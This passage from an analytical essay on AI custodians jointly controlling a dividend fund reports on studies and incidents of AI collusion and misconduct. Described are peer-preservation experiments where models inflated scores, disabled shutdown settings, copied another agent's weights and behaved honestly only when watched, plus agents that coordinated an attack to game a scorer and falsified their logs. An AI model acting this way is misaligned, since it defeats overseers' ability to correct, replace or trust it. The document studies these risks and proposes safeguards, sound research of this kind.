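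The measurements support his caution. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no publicly stated link between them. In the Colombian test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Google's Gemini than like Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The evidence on model families is mixed. *Hidden Clones* measured a correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them, but *Shared Item-Level Error* found no clear difference.

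Ghanem proposes measuring independence for each pair of systems. Suppose one custodian checks another's decisions and misses 10 percent of the errors that testers plant but 30 percent of the errors that the other custodian makes itself. The ratio is 3, whereas independent systems would have a ratio of 1. The same checker might be independent of one custodian but not of another, so a seven-member panel needs results for all 21 pairs, with each member of a pair checking the other.

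Shared errors also make custodians less reliable at checking each other. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that the graders overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. A custodian asked to certify another's reading of the mandate could likewise approve a mistake it would have made itself.

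### Seven custodians and a new price index

Suppose the mandate promises a dividend of constant purchasing power and ties it to the national consumer price index, which tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods. After twenty years, the statistics office replaces the index with one that assumes households switch to cheaper goods when prices change. The new index rises by 2.2 percent a year instead of 2.5. The custodians must decide whether payments linked to the new index still meet the promise.

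There is a respectable economic argument that they do, since a household that can switch needs less money to stay as well off. But people who live on the dividend may already buy the cheapest food, and the drafters may have meant that the payment should always buy the same basket. If so, accepting the new index breaks the promise. The dividend would fall behind the old index by only about 0.3 percent a year, but after thirty years it would be 8 percent lower.

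All seven custodians could accept the change without communicating. They would have seen the economists' argument many times in training, and they would all read the same announcement from the statistics office. Because the question has a yes-or-no answer, any custodians that got it wrong would give the same wrong answer. The question is also new, and the code study found that failures overlapped more on unusual cases. The correct answer may be that neither index keeps the promise, but the models in the Colombian test regularly missed answers such as "none of the above" and chose a concrete, plausible option instead. They also failed on a court ruling issued after their training, and a recent ruling might settle the meaning of "purchasing power".

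The most common fault in Ron and colleagues' experiment also came from a familiar idea that is nearly right. The instructions specified the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. That circle is the smallest one for some triangles and too large for others.

Voting increases the chance of error when most members tend to choose the wrong answer. If each custodian independently has an 80 percent chance of accepting the new index, at least five will accept it 85 percent of the time, so the panel is more likely to make the mistake than a single custodian.

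All these experiments measure mistakes rather than loyalty, so a custodian that understood the promise perfectly but chose to break it, or to protect another custodian that had broken it, could get full marks. None of them tests constitutional interpretation over decades, during which the economy, the meaning of words and the custodians themselves would change. The Colombian test comes closest, but experts had fixed the answers to its multiple-choice questions in advance. When the models had to write their own answers, none scored above 0.45 for correctness, and only about half of the legal rules they cited were right.

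### Making the custodians differ

Using different developers is worthwhile, since mixed groups in the code study gained nearly twice as much from voting as groups drawn from one model. The combination also matters. With five versions, the least similar pair of models achieved 69 percent of the gain that independent errors would allow, compared with an average of 44 percent. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) argues against choosing members by individual accuracy alone. It also shows why adding members cannot replace diversity. In its model, if each member errs 10 percent of the time and half of the variation behind the errors is shared by all members, a vote among an unlimited number of members will still be wrong 3.5 percent of the time.

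Different training data might help more, but none of these studies trained models on deliberately separate data. A custodian trained mainly on another country's law might not make an assumption that the others share, but it might also interpret the mandate less accurately. Giving copies of one model different instructions is cheaper, but the code study found that this made little difference, and *Model Capability Dominates* found that assigning voters different reasoning strategies did not help.

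Another way to create diversity is to give the systems different values. AI companies write documents, sometimes called constitutions, that describe the values their models should have, and use them in training. *A Thousand AI Constitutions* argues that each leading company should build many AIs from many constitutions, rather than a single AI. It argues that this would reduce risk, make AI more politically legitimate, produce value that no single system would, and avoid locking in one set of values. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a more modest plan, in which a council of 100 representative citizens would select three constitutions from a pool.

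Custodians with different values could help a dividend panel find hidden assumptions. For example, one trained to give priority to the poorest residents might check who can really switch to cheaper goods. But models built by one company on the same base could still make the same factual errors, even if their constitutions differ. Custodians with different values would also block one another more often, so such diversity is safer for rule changes than for the monthly payment. All the custodians would still need to put the mandate above their own constitutions, or the residents' income would depend on the values of whichever custodians had five votes.

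Human members would bring experience that no AI system has, such as living on the dividend. Ghanem argues that people should keep authority over what the rules are meant to achieve, but he warns that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it, so human members would have to record their decisions first. Even then, their errors would not be wholly independent, since the programmers whose programs failed together in 1986 were people at two different universities. If a jury of residents also had to approve any new reading of the mandate, and had an independent 50 percent chance of spotting the mistake about the price index, the chance of the mistake passing would fall from 85 to about 43 percent. However, the jury would also be one more body that could block a justified change.

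Custodians could also publish their reasons along with their votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) recommends examining the models' reasoning because one shared bias can lead many of them to the same wrong answer. If all seven decisions on the price index relied on the assumption that households can switch, an outside reader could see that the panel had only one argument.

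A software update could undo any of these choices, because a maker could adopt a new base model or copy a rival's training methods. The panel would therefore have to repeat the measurements on every new version before giving it a key share. The questions should be secret, to keep them out of training data, and should include many edge cases. If five custodians never made the same mistake on a thousand questions, the panel could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that they make the same mistake on less than 0.3 percent of questions. At a rate of 0.3 percent, a panel that settled a hundred questions a year would have a 26 percent chance of at least one joint error each year. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, concluded that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure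 rates that life-critical software needs.

Someone must also write the answer key. This is easy for questions about compound interest, but whoever chose the correct answers about the price index would also be deciding what the promise means.

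## Experiments and incidents: AI systems that side with each other

A custodian that fully understands the mandate may still help another custodian break it. Researchers have begun to test for this with AI agents, which are models that can use tools and act on their own. They give the agents a shared task and an opportunity to work together against it, then observe whether they do.

### A private channel for two agents

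*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives teams of agents tasks such as dividing up software jobs, scheduling meetings and moving supplies between hospitals. In the software task, each agent represents an engineer with particular skills and free hours. The agents discuss who should do what, and then each claims at most one job. The team scores points for finishing jobs, especially urgent ones, and loses points when a job goes to an unsuitable engineer or two agents claim the same one.

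Normally all the agents talk on one public channel. For the test, the researchers picked two agents at random and gave them an extra channel that the others could not see. Nothing in the instructions hinted at collusion.

One measure of collusion, the coalition advantage, is based on the agents' actions. An agent's regret is the most additional reward it could have received by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the pair. If the others have an average regret of 5 and the pair has 2, the advantage is 3, meaning the pair did better for itself. The researchers also had an AI model read the conversations and rate them from 0, for no evidence of collusion, to 5, for collusion that dominated the discussion.

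The private channel increased the coalition advantage in 11 of the 19 models tested, which is close to what chance would produce. A fair coin tossed 19 times gives at least 11 heads about a third of the time. The average increase was 0.31, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero. The conversation ratings rose more reliably, but by an average of 0.51 points, only about half the distance between "no evidence" and "very weak hints". In one private message that the paper reprints, an agent suggests avoiding duplicate jobs, which would have helped the whole team.

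The measured harm was therefore slight, and Nakamura and colleagues describe the effect mainly as attempted collusion that did not go beyond conversation. GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. When the researchers expanded its test from 10 runs to 50, its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 on average, just enough to be statistically significant. However, they had picked it for further testing because its first result was high.

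In another condition, they told the pair to maximise its joint reward. The coalition advantage then rose in 15 of the 19 models, and conversation ratings rose by at least a point in 15. Even so, agents often planned to collude and then chose actions that did not help them. Agents running Kimi K2 gained little even when they could choose first and better jobs were available. Some conspirators tried to pressure their colleagues but ended up claiming the same job as each other. These failures may reflect a lack of skill more than of willingness, in which case better models could overcome them. The study offers some evidence against that worry, because larger models tended to gain less than smaller ones from a private channel they had not been told to exploit.

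In the hospital task, conspirators did best when one of them controlled the shared supplies, and those told to stay covert could benefit while the hospitals' overall results stayed close to normal. On a dividend panel, the custodian that maintains the list of residents or collects the pieces of each signature would have similar influence, so it matters which custodians collude. An auditor who checked only the total amount paid might not notice that such a custodian was misusing its position.

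Monitoring the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records each reduced collusion significantly. But it isn't clear whether the channel's secrecy or the extra chance to talk caused the original effect.

### Protecting a colleague from shutdown

Shielding a faulty custodian takes much less coordination than robbing the fund. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026, ICML) tested whether AI models would protect another AI agent without being asked. All eight models did so in at least some cases. Three came from Chinese developers (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7), and the others were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the Pro and Flash versions of Google's Gemini 3.

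A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, describes the six scenarios. In one, the model scores 20 pieces of another agent's work and has information that a low total will lead to that agent's shutdown. The work is bad enough that an honest score would fail it. In another, the model has to clear out a server that holds the other agent's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company file or the model's memory shows that the two have worked together before, and the model sees a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The model's instructions include nothing about protecting the agent.

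The models gave inflated scores, disabled shutdown settings or copied the weights elsewhere. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reported that some graded accurately when they thought people were watching and falsified the scores when they did not. An announced audit of the custodians could therefore mislead the inspector.

According to Rambler's Russian news report *ИИ-модели без команды начали защищать друг друга от отключения*, Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown of an agent it did not regard as a partner about 15 percent of the time, but almost always protected a partner. *I modelli di intelligenza artificiale sono stati sorpresi a salvarsi segretamente* (2026), an Italian article from Ancora Fischia il Vento, puts that model's peak rate at 99.7 percent and says that Gemini 3 Pro moved the other agent's weights in 97 percent of attempts.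 Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task and called the shutdown unethical. The highest figures are peaks across versions of a scenario, so they overstate the average rate.

AnIntent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* reports that critics suspected the set-up had produced the result, perhaps because the models recognised a simulation. Yujin Potter replied that her team had never claimed the models were truly motivated to protect their peers. The researchers' possible explanations included imitation of human behaviour, a general reluctance to harm other agents, and something like solidarity among AIs (Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*).

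The replication tested five of the eight models and confirmed that most of them protected cooperative peers more than uncooperative ones, although the size of the effect was less certain. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it repeated the same test on Gemini 3 Flash, possibly because Google had changed the model. The replication then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, it found no significant difference between the protection given to humans and to AIs, which casts doubt on solidarity among AIs as the explanation. A custodian might therefore be just as lenient towards a human contractor who had mishandled the residents' records.

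The models' reasoning suggests they did not simply overlook their instructions. In 99 percent of cases where Kimi K2.5 protected a peer, its written reasoning included both an acknowledgement of the conflict with its instructions and a justification for going ahead. More reasoning made the behaviour more common in Gemini 3 Flash but less common in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2, so letting custodians think for longer would not reliably prevent it.

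### Replacing a faulty custodian

In the 5-of-7 panel, replacing a custodian takes five signatures. If the faulty custodian votes to keep its place, two of its six colleagues can block the replacement by protecting it. If each colleague independently has a 15 percent chance of doing so, the replacement fails 22 percent of the time. At a 50 percent chance, it fails 89 percent of the time. An open refusal like Claude Haiku's is more honest than a falsified score, but it counts equally against the replacement, and a second colleague's refusal would block it.

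The problem could get worse over time. After ten years, the custodians would have completed 120 monthly payments together, and this kind of cooperative history made protection strongest in the experiments.

Reporting a fault is easier to safeguard than replacing a custodian, because a single report is enough. If each of the six colleagues has a 50 percent chance of not reporting a fault, at least one will report it 98 percent of the time, provided they decide independently. This is another reason to let any one custodian publish evidence. The panel could also ask custodians for specific facts without telling them what will happen to the colleague concerned. In the experiments, the models had information that a bad result would mean a shutdown, and nobody has shown how much they would protect their peers without it.

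Choosing custodians from different makers may also help. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) studied how much models from five companies appeared to consider one another's welfare, for example by supporting an agent that expressed distress. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for models of their own family than for others. So a custodian might be stricter with a rival company's system than with a copy of itself. But the study measured consideration in everyday work, and a model that showed a rival's system less consideration could still refuse to sign off on replacing it.

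### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several of its models, to take a test of hacking skills, and had meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them, including the 700 attackers, found a way to communicate on a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days.

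The figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that many of the agents on the board had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. These agents all had the goal of getting the automatic scorer to pass them anyway, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

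The agents divided up the work. One coordinator sent out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents passed on parts of their assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to this coordinator. Some agents risked their own test results to run experiments that would give the group useful information. In economic models of collusion, each conspirator usually pursues its own gain, so these models might underestimate this kind of cooperation.

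At least one agent judged the attack malicious and declined to take part, according to an excerpt in the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*. The agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. A dividend panel should therefore keep its audit records where the custodians cannot alter them.

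The investigation had limits. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and there was so much material that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read it, though they described those agents as often unreliable. A reader on LessWrong criticised OpenAI's terms of access as restrictive. METR said it had noted any redactions important to its conclusions and praised the company for inviting outsiders in early.

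All the agents came from one developer, so the incident shows coordination among one maker's systems, not between rivals. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) mentions another single-developer case, from September 2026, in which 100 agents at Google DeepMind coordinated to cheat on an evaluation. The immediate lesson for the panel concerns the backup copies each maker might run of its own custodian. If one maker's copies conspired against it, the panel would lose one custodian, and the other six should be able to contain the damage.

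A shared interest could still lead rival systems to cooperate. Suppose custodians were replaced for failing an annual audit, and the audit included a requirement that none of them could meet, such as following two contradictory rules. All seven custodians would then have a reason to deceive the auditors, much as the agents with impossible tasks had a reason to deceive the scorer. A panel can reduce this risk by testing its audits carefully and letting custodians report impossible requirements without penalty.

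### Detecting collusion

Reading the custodians' messages may not reveal collusion, because conspirators may write nothing suspicious where others can see it. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulated committees in which some members secretly tried to push through a bad decision. In 57 percent of the attempts, no conspirator argued for that decision in public before the vote. The best detector the researchers could build from public positions caught only 5 percent of attempts when limited to one false alarm per hundred honest cases.

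It is also hard to decide which conversations count as collusion. In the Colosseum study, the AI judge agreed reasonably well with people on the simple question of whether collusion had occurred, but less well about manipulation. A smaller judge model gave lower ratings and so found less collusion.

Another approach uses a probe, a small program trained to recognise patterns in the numbers that a model computes while it writes. Researchers often measure a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random colluder a higher suspicion score than a random honest agent. Guessing has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. Published probes for collusion had come close to 1, but in those tests every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. The probes could therefore score well by detecting the instruction.

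To check this, Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. One published probe could not tell these agents from the colluders at all. The researchers then trained better probes and got these results:

| What the probe had to tell apart | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Colluders and agents that refused the instruction | 1.00 |
| The same agents, with the instruction removed from what the model reads | 0.61 |
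| Agents that freely chose to collude and agents that declined, with the instruction removed | 0.73 |
| Agents trained to collude and honest agents, with no instruction at all | 0.995 |

The third row is probably closest to a custodian that decides on its own to break the mandate. The last row is encouraging for cases where a maker has secretly trained its custodian to collude, though a real saboteur might also train it to evade probes. A simple rule based only on the votes reached 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing beforehand, when the panel could still have stopped the order.

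The probe in the third row caught 45 percent of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Suppose the panel makes 1,000 decisions in ten years and custodians collude on one of them. The probe would raise about ten false alarms and have a 45 percent chance of catching the real case, so only about one alarm in 23 would be genuine. Such a probe might be useful for choosing which decisions to investigate, but letting it suspend a custodian automatically would be dangerous.

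Such probes also need examples of collusion to learn from, and real incidents may look different from those examples. Molinari and Bettineschi tried to avoid this problem by looking for ideas that two agents share but the rest of the group does not. Without labelled examples, their method reached an AUROC of 0.921, compared with 0.993 for a trained probe. It did little better than guessing when agents had different roles, because honest agents with related jobs also share ideas. It also requires every agent to run the same model, so it could not compare custodians from seven makers.

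A mixed panel would therefore need a separate probe for each system, and each maker would have to give inspectors access to its model's internal workings. Someone would also have to examine all the results together. Mohsin and Rahman cite research in which an attack divided among several copies of a model got past monitors that checked one copy at a time.

### An experiment with separately built custodians

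A dividend panel would have to work for decades, whereas the Colosseum agents made one set of choices, Mohsin and Rahman's committees talked for four rounds, and the Hugging Face agents worked together for five days. Most of the Colosseum teams also ran on a single model, and none of these studies put systems from different makers in joint charge of a mandate.

Awareness of being tested could distort the results in either direction. Models that behave better when observed would look safer than they are, while models that treat an artificial scenario as a story might behave worse than they would in real work. The target of the Hugging Face attack was real, so the problem is not confined to invented scenarios. But those agents knew that a scorer would judge them, and they were trying to beat it.

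A better experiment would give seven systems from seven companies a simulated fund and a written mandate. Over ten simulated years, they would approve 120 monthly payments, update the list of residents and keep their memories from one month to the next. For comparison, other panels would consist of seven copies of one model. In half the panels of each type, some members would share a private channel.

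At a random point, the researchers would alter one custodian so that it began, for example, to leave a district off the list. The other six could discover this from the records. The researchers would measure whether any of them reported it, whether five signed the replacement, and how many residents went unpaid in the meantime. In some runs, the evidence would point to an innocent custodian, because an enemy could easily manipulate a panel that replaced every suspect.

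Further runs could help separate the possible reasons for shielding by varying whether the suspect is a copy, a rival's system or a human clerk, and whether the custodians know that a report would lead to the suspect's removal. Other runs could include an audit that no honest custodian could pass, to see whether rival systems would cooperate to pass it dishonestly. The fault should appear among large amounts of routine work, and the researchers should check the custodians' reasoning for signs that they recognised the test.

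About 140 runs of each type of panel would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a 15 percent rate of shielding and a 5 percent rate. All the Colosseum experiments together cost about $2,000. Ten-year simulations would cost more, but still a tiny amount compared with a trillion-dollar fund.

If none of 140 mixed panels shielded a faulty colleague, the researchers could say with 95 percent confidence that such shielding happens in at most about 2 percent of ten-year runs. At that rate, a real panel would still have a 19 percent chance of shielding a colleague at least once in a century. As with the tests for shared errors, the researchers would have to repeat the experiment for every new version.

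## The record of shared-key systems in use

Shared keys already protect things of real value, and several have failed in public.

### The internet's master key

Browsers look up web addresses in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. The root zone, at the top of the directory, is a list of where to find the records for .com, .org and every national domain. Since 2010 the operators have signed this list so that computers can detect forged entries. One master key signs a series of working keys, and those sign the list, as a serving officer of the system explains in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025).

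ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the DNS, keeps the master key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. It holds a signing ceremony at one of them about four times a year. Each site has seven officers, who may not be affiliated with ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. At least three must normally attend. They open deposit boxes that contain smart cards, and any three cards switch on the signing device. ICANN's staff then follow a script while the officers check seals and serial numbers, and anyone can watch online.

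Seven other people hold recovery shares. Any five of them can rebuild the key that protects the backups, the same threshold as in the example panel. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), issued by the part of ICANN that runs the root key, requires each holder to prove once a year that they still have their share, which can reveal a lost share while enough others remain to rebuild the key.

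IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 officers from 13 countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile, Sri Lanka and Iceland, with only one from the United States. Of the 21 people who became officers or recovery holders in 2010, 17 have since left. IANA replaced them gradually and kept the ceremonies going, which is encouraging for a panel that would have to replace its custodians for generations.

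Unlike a threshold signature, this arrangement gives no officer a piece of the master key. The whole key is inside the device, and the officers control access to the cards that switch it on. IANA's policy requires each site to store everything needed to activate its devices. All the cards have the same PIN, 11223344, which is published in the policy, so the protection comes from the safes, guards, cameras and witnesses. Someone who controlled the building and had enough time to drill into the safes would not need any officer's consent.

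ICANN accepted this weakness because it also feared a stoppage. It designed the sites so that staff could hold a ceremony without the officers in a disaster, and they had to do so in 2020.

### The jammed safe and the pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a key ceremony in El Segundo, ICANN was replacing the ageing locks on its two safes when one of the old locks failed and the safe would not open. Davies postponed the ceremony and noted in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) that a complete replica of the facility was available in Virginia.

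*Drilling for the KSK* (APNIC, 2020) is an account by an officer who was there. The manufacturer's remedy for a failed lock was to drill through the safe. ICANN expected this to take a few hours, but it took two days. The officers had come from around the world for a two-day visit, and the ceremony could go ahead only because three of them could stay longer. They finished on Saturday evening, 15 February.

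The delay did no harm because the signatures were for the quarter starting in April, some six weeks away.

The pandemic was a harder problem, because it kept the officers away from both sites. The next ceremony was due in Culpeper on 23 April. ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) set out four options in order of preference:

- hold the ceremony as planned, with at least three officers present
- find a date when the three Culpeper officers who lived in the United States could all attend
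- hold it in El Segundo with a minimum of local staff and no officers in the room
- stop signing the root zone and ask network operators everywhere to switch off their signature checks

The second option shows how a travel ban can change a threshold in practice without a vote. If each of seven officers has a 90 percent chance of attending, at least three will come 99.98 percent of the time. If only three can travel, the three-of-seven rule becomes three of three in practice, and the chance of meeting it falls to 73 percent.

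ICANN chose the third option. Davies (2020) explained in *Update on KSK Ceremony 41* that four officers sent their credentials to four substitutes in the Los Angeles area. The substitutes were ICANN staff, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. Seven people carried out the ceremony on site, and the officers followed it remotely.

The device still needed three cards, but employees of the same organisation now held them. An earlier version of the plan had included drilling open the officers' deposit boxes. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that using the credentials without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. ICANN tried to limit the damage by consulting the officers beforehand, bringing in an outside auditor and letting remote viewers raise objections during the ceremony. Nobody appears to have misused the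 key, but for one day the system relied on publicity for the protection that the threshold was supposed to provide.

ICANN's internal policy committee changed the signing rules on 6 April 2020, ten days before the board approved the plan and 17 days before the ceremony. A dividend panel would face a similar temptation if a war cut off three of its seven custodians. Someone would propose moving their key shares to machines the others could reach, with good reason, because households would be waiting for their money. The mandate should settle in advance who may approve such a move, how long it may last and how the panel would return to normal.

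The staff also signed nine months of material instead of three, to avoid needing another ceremony that year. The next ceremony, on 11 February 2021, also covered nine months, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*. Under IANA's policy, each of these advance signatures is valid for at most 21 days. A similar limit on payment orders signed in advance would let the bank's software reject any order presented too early or too late.

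### Two sites in one country

The root key's officers come from 13 countries, but the key depends on the United States, which hosts both of its sites. If the US government closed them, the officers could do nothing about it. During the pandemic, ICANN discussed special guidance with the government in case ICANN needed help keeping access to its facilities.

In *A response to “Second IANA Naming Function Review Team (IFR2) Initial Report”*, Michaelson (2025), one of the Culpeper officers, asked ICANN for a formal review of whether to put a signing site outside the United States. He suggested Geneva or Singapore. He worried that visa or immigration problems could keep out so many officers that the pandemic workaround would become routine, but he had no complaint about ICANN's staff.

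The obstacle may be contractual. Hawker (2025), in *DNSSEC Root Key Signing Key (KSK) for the Domain Name System*, reads the contract between ICANN and its operating affiliate as forbidding work outside the United States. ICANN's July 2016 draft, *Naming Function Agreement* (2016), required "all primary operations and systems" to remain in the country. The contract dates from the US government's handover of its stewardship of these functions, which it had announced in March 2014, according to ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016). The equipment stayed within reach of US courts and police after the handover.

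Each site holds everything needed to sign, so moving one to Geneva would let signing continue if either government closed the site on its territory. But this 1-of-2 arrangement between states would also increase the risk of misuse, because either government could seize a complete signing system. The custodian proposal puts only one or two key shares in each state, so that no state can sign alone.

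The root key also shows how long it takes to replace a key that much of the world relies on. ICANN generated a new key in April 2023, but a change to new hardware required it to generate another in April 2024. It published that key in January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, ICANN announced four days later that the change had gone to plan, although it was looking into reports that some systems had been affected. ICANN plans to revoke the old key in January 2027.

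ICANN's planned key replacement took two and a half years from the creation of the final key to its first use, with no attacker trying to interfere. A dividend panel would have fewer systems to update, perhaps a few dozen banks and registries, but it could not count on their cooperation during a political dispute. It would also have to watch its hardware suppliers, because a single change of equipment made ICANN discard a new key intended for both of its American sites, which had seemed to be independent backups.

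### The election nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main academic society for cryptographers, held an election in 2025 using Helios, an online voting system that encrypts the ballots. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and the IACR required all three parts so that no two trustees could fix the outcome or read individual votes. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the IACR's announcement that one trustee had "irretrievably lost" their key, which made it technically impossible to obtain the result.

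Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) names the trustee as Moti Yung, who co-wrote the 1995 paper on refreshing key shares before an attacker can collect enough of them. It is hard to imagine a better-qualified keyholder, so choosing experts is evidently not enough to prevent lost keys.

The IACR decided to rerun the election and require only two of the three trustees. A reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that two trustees could now collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent. Another suggested five trustees with a threshold of three. The table compares these choices, assuming each trustee has an independent 5 percent chance of losing the key. The 5 percent is again only illustrative.

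| Trustees required | Chance of losing the result | Trustees needed to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 14% | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 3 |

Adding two trustees would have kept the original protection against collusion and made a lost result more than a hundred times less likely. But it would have required finding two more people who were independent of the others. A dividend panel would need more makers and more host states, which could be much harder to find than two more cryptographers.

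The IACR could recover because its members were able to vote again. A fund that held its assets on a blockchain could not recover if too many key shares were lost, because no court can make the ledger accept a transfer without a valid signature. Assets held through ordinary banks would be safer in this respect, since a court could order the bank to accept a new key. However, the court could then bypass the panel, and a hostile government might try to control the court. A simpler precaution is a regular check like the one IANA requires of its recovery holders each year. A panel could have every custodian take part in a harmless test signature each week and replace any that failed before two others did.

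### Three signers looking at one page

In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in the largest known theft of its kind. The money was in a wallet that required three people's signatures, and all three signed. None of the signers was corrupt, and the thieves did not need to break or steal their keys.

Bybit's staff prepared what looked like a routine transfer on a web page run by Safe, which supplied the wallet software. The thieves had broken into Safe's systems and altered the page. It displayed the expected transfer, but the order that reached the signers' devices gave the thieves control of the wallet. The devices did not show that order in a form a person could easily check, so the signers relied on the page. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

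All three signers relied on the same page's description of the order, so compromising that page was enough to compromise all three approvals. If each signer had read orders on a separate system, and each system had an independent 1 percent chance of being compromised, the chance of all three being compromised would have been one in a million. With one shared page carrying the same 1 percent risk, the chance was 1 percent, and requiring seven signatures instead of three would not have lowered it.

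AI custodians would have an advantage over Bybit's signers because they could examine the full machine-readable order every time, including the parts that people find tedious or unreadable. This would help only if each custodian read the order with software from its own maker. If all seven used the same program to translate orders into plain language, an intruder could deceive them all by altering that program. The same risk applies to any legal summary they receive from a common source.

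A panel could also have the bank describe each action before taking it. Each custodian would receive this description over a separate connection and compare it with its own reading of the order. The thieves would then have to compromise the bank as well as the page. For large transfers, the custodians could run the order on a test copy of the accounts and check the resulting balances. Bybit's order would have stood out in such a test because it changed who controlled the wallet.

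The monthly limit that would make collusion less profitable also helps when honest signers make a mistake. But an order that can change the rules, like the one Bybit's staff signed, can remove the limit first.

### Two deceived signers out of five

Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, lost about $280 million to thieves in April 2026. Any two of its five signers could exercise its administrative powers, and the thieves deceived two of them into signing. The order they signed took effect without a waiting period, so nobody had a chance to notice the deception and reverse the order.

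Drift was hard to paralyse because it needed only two of its five signers to act, so four would have had to refuse to block it. But the low threshold gave much less protection against deception than having five signers might suggest. If a thief has a 10 percent chance of deceiving each signer independently, the chance of deceiving at least two of five is 8.1 percent, barely better than relying on a single signer. Requiring three signatures would reduce it to 0.9 percent.

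These figures hold only if the thief's chances with each signer are independent. They may not be, because people in one organisation tend to know the same colleagues, use the same chat channels and trust the same contacts. Two AI custodians could also share a weakness, such as being deceived by the same forged document. A thief could also practise on copies of the AI systems thousands of times, which nobody can do with a human signer.

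A lower threshold can still make sense for fixed monthly payments, but what happened at Drift shows why it must apply only to them. If two or three signatures can also change limits, appoint new signers or alter what counts as collateral for a loan, only the low threshold protects the whole treasury.

### Delays before an order takes effect

A delay gives people time to discover that an order is not what it seemed. After enough custodians had signed, the order would become public but would not take effect for a fixed period. Any signer could withdraw its signature during that time, and the order would lapse if too few signatures remained.

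This rule adds no new veto. A custodian that withdraws could have refused to sign, so blocking an order still takes the same number of custodians. But if any custodian could cancel any order, one captured custodian could stop the panel permanently.

In the Drift example, if each deceived signer has a 60 percent chance of discovering the truth during the delay, the chance that a given signer is still deceived at the end falls from 10 percent to 4 percent. The chance that at least two are still deceived falls from 8.1 percent to 1.5 percent. The benefit is smaller if all the signers rely on the same source when they check again, so the published order should be readable by outsiders using their own tools. A delay on changes to Bybit's wallet would have given its staff, and anyone else who decoded the order, time to see that the order handed over control of the wallet.

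The root key has a safeguard of this kind. Computers that check the root zone's signatures can update their trusted key automatically, but only after observing the new key for 30 days, as ICANN explained before the October 2026 change. An intruder who published a false key would therefore have to keep it publicly visible for a month before those computers trusted it.

For a dividend, the length of the delay should depend on the action. A payment within the usual limits, to residents already on the list, could go out at once. A change of bank or payment formula could wait 30 days. The delay for replacing a custodian is harder to set, because a long one leaves a corrupt custodian in office and a short one helps an attacker who has framed an honest custodian. The panel could suspend the accused custodian's power to sign immediately and delay appointing its successor. But each suspension leaves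 fewer custodians to sign payments, so a second or third should require more evidence than the first.

The bank or ledger would have to enforce the delay, since deceived custodians cannot be relied on to do so. Any order to shorten the delay must also wait for the full period, or an attacker would remove the delay first. In an emergency, such as the fund's bank being about to collapse, 30 days would be far too long, so the mandate might let five custodians move the money immediately to one of several banks approved in advance.

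### AI systems that already decide together

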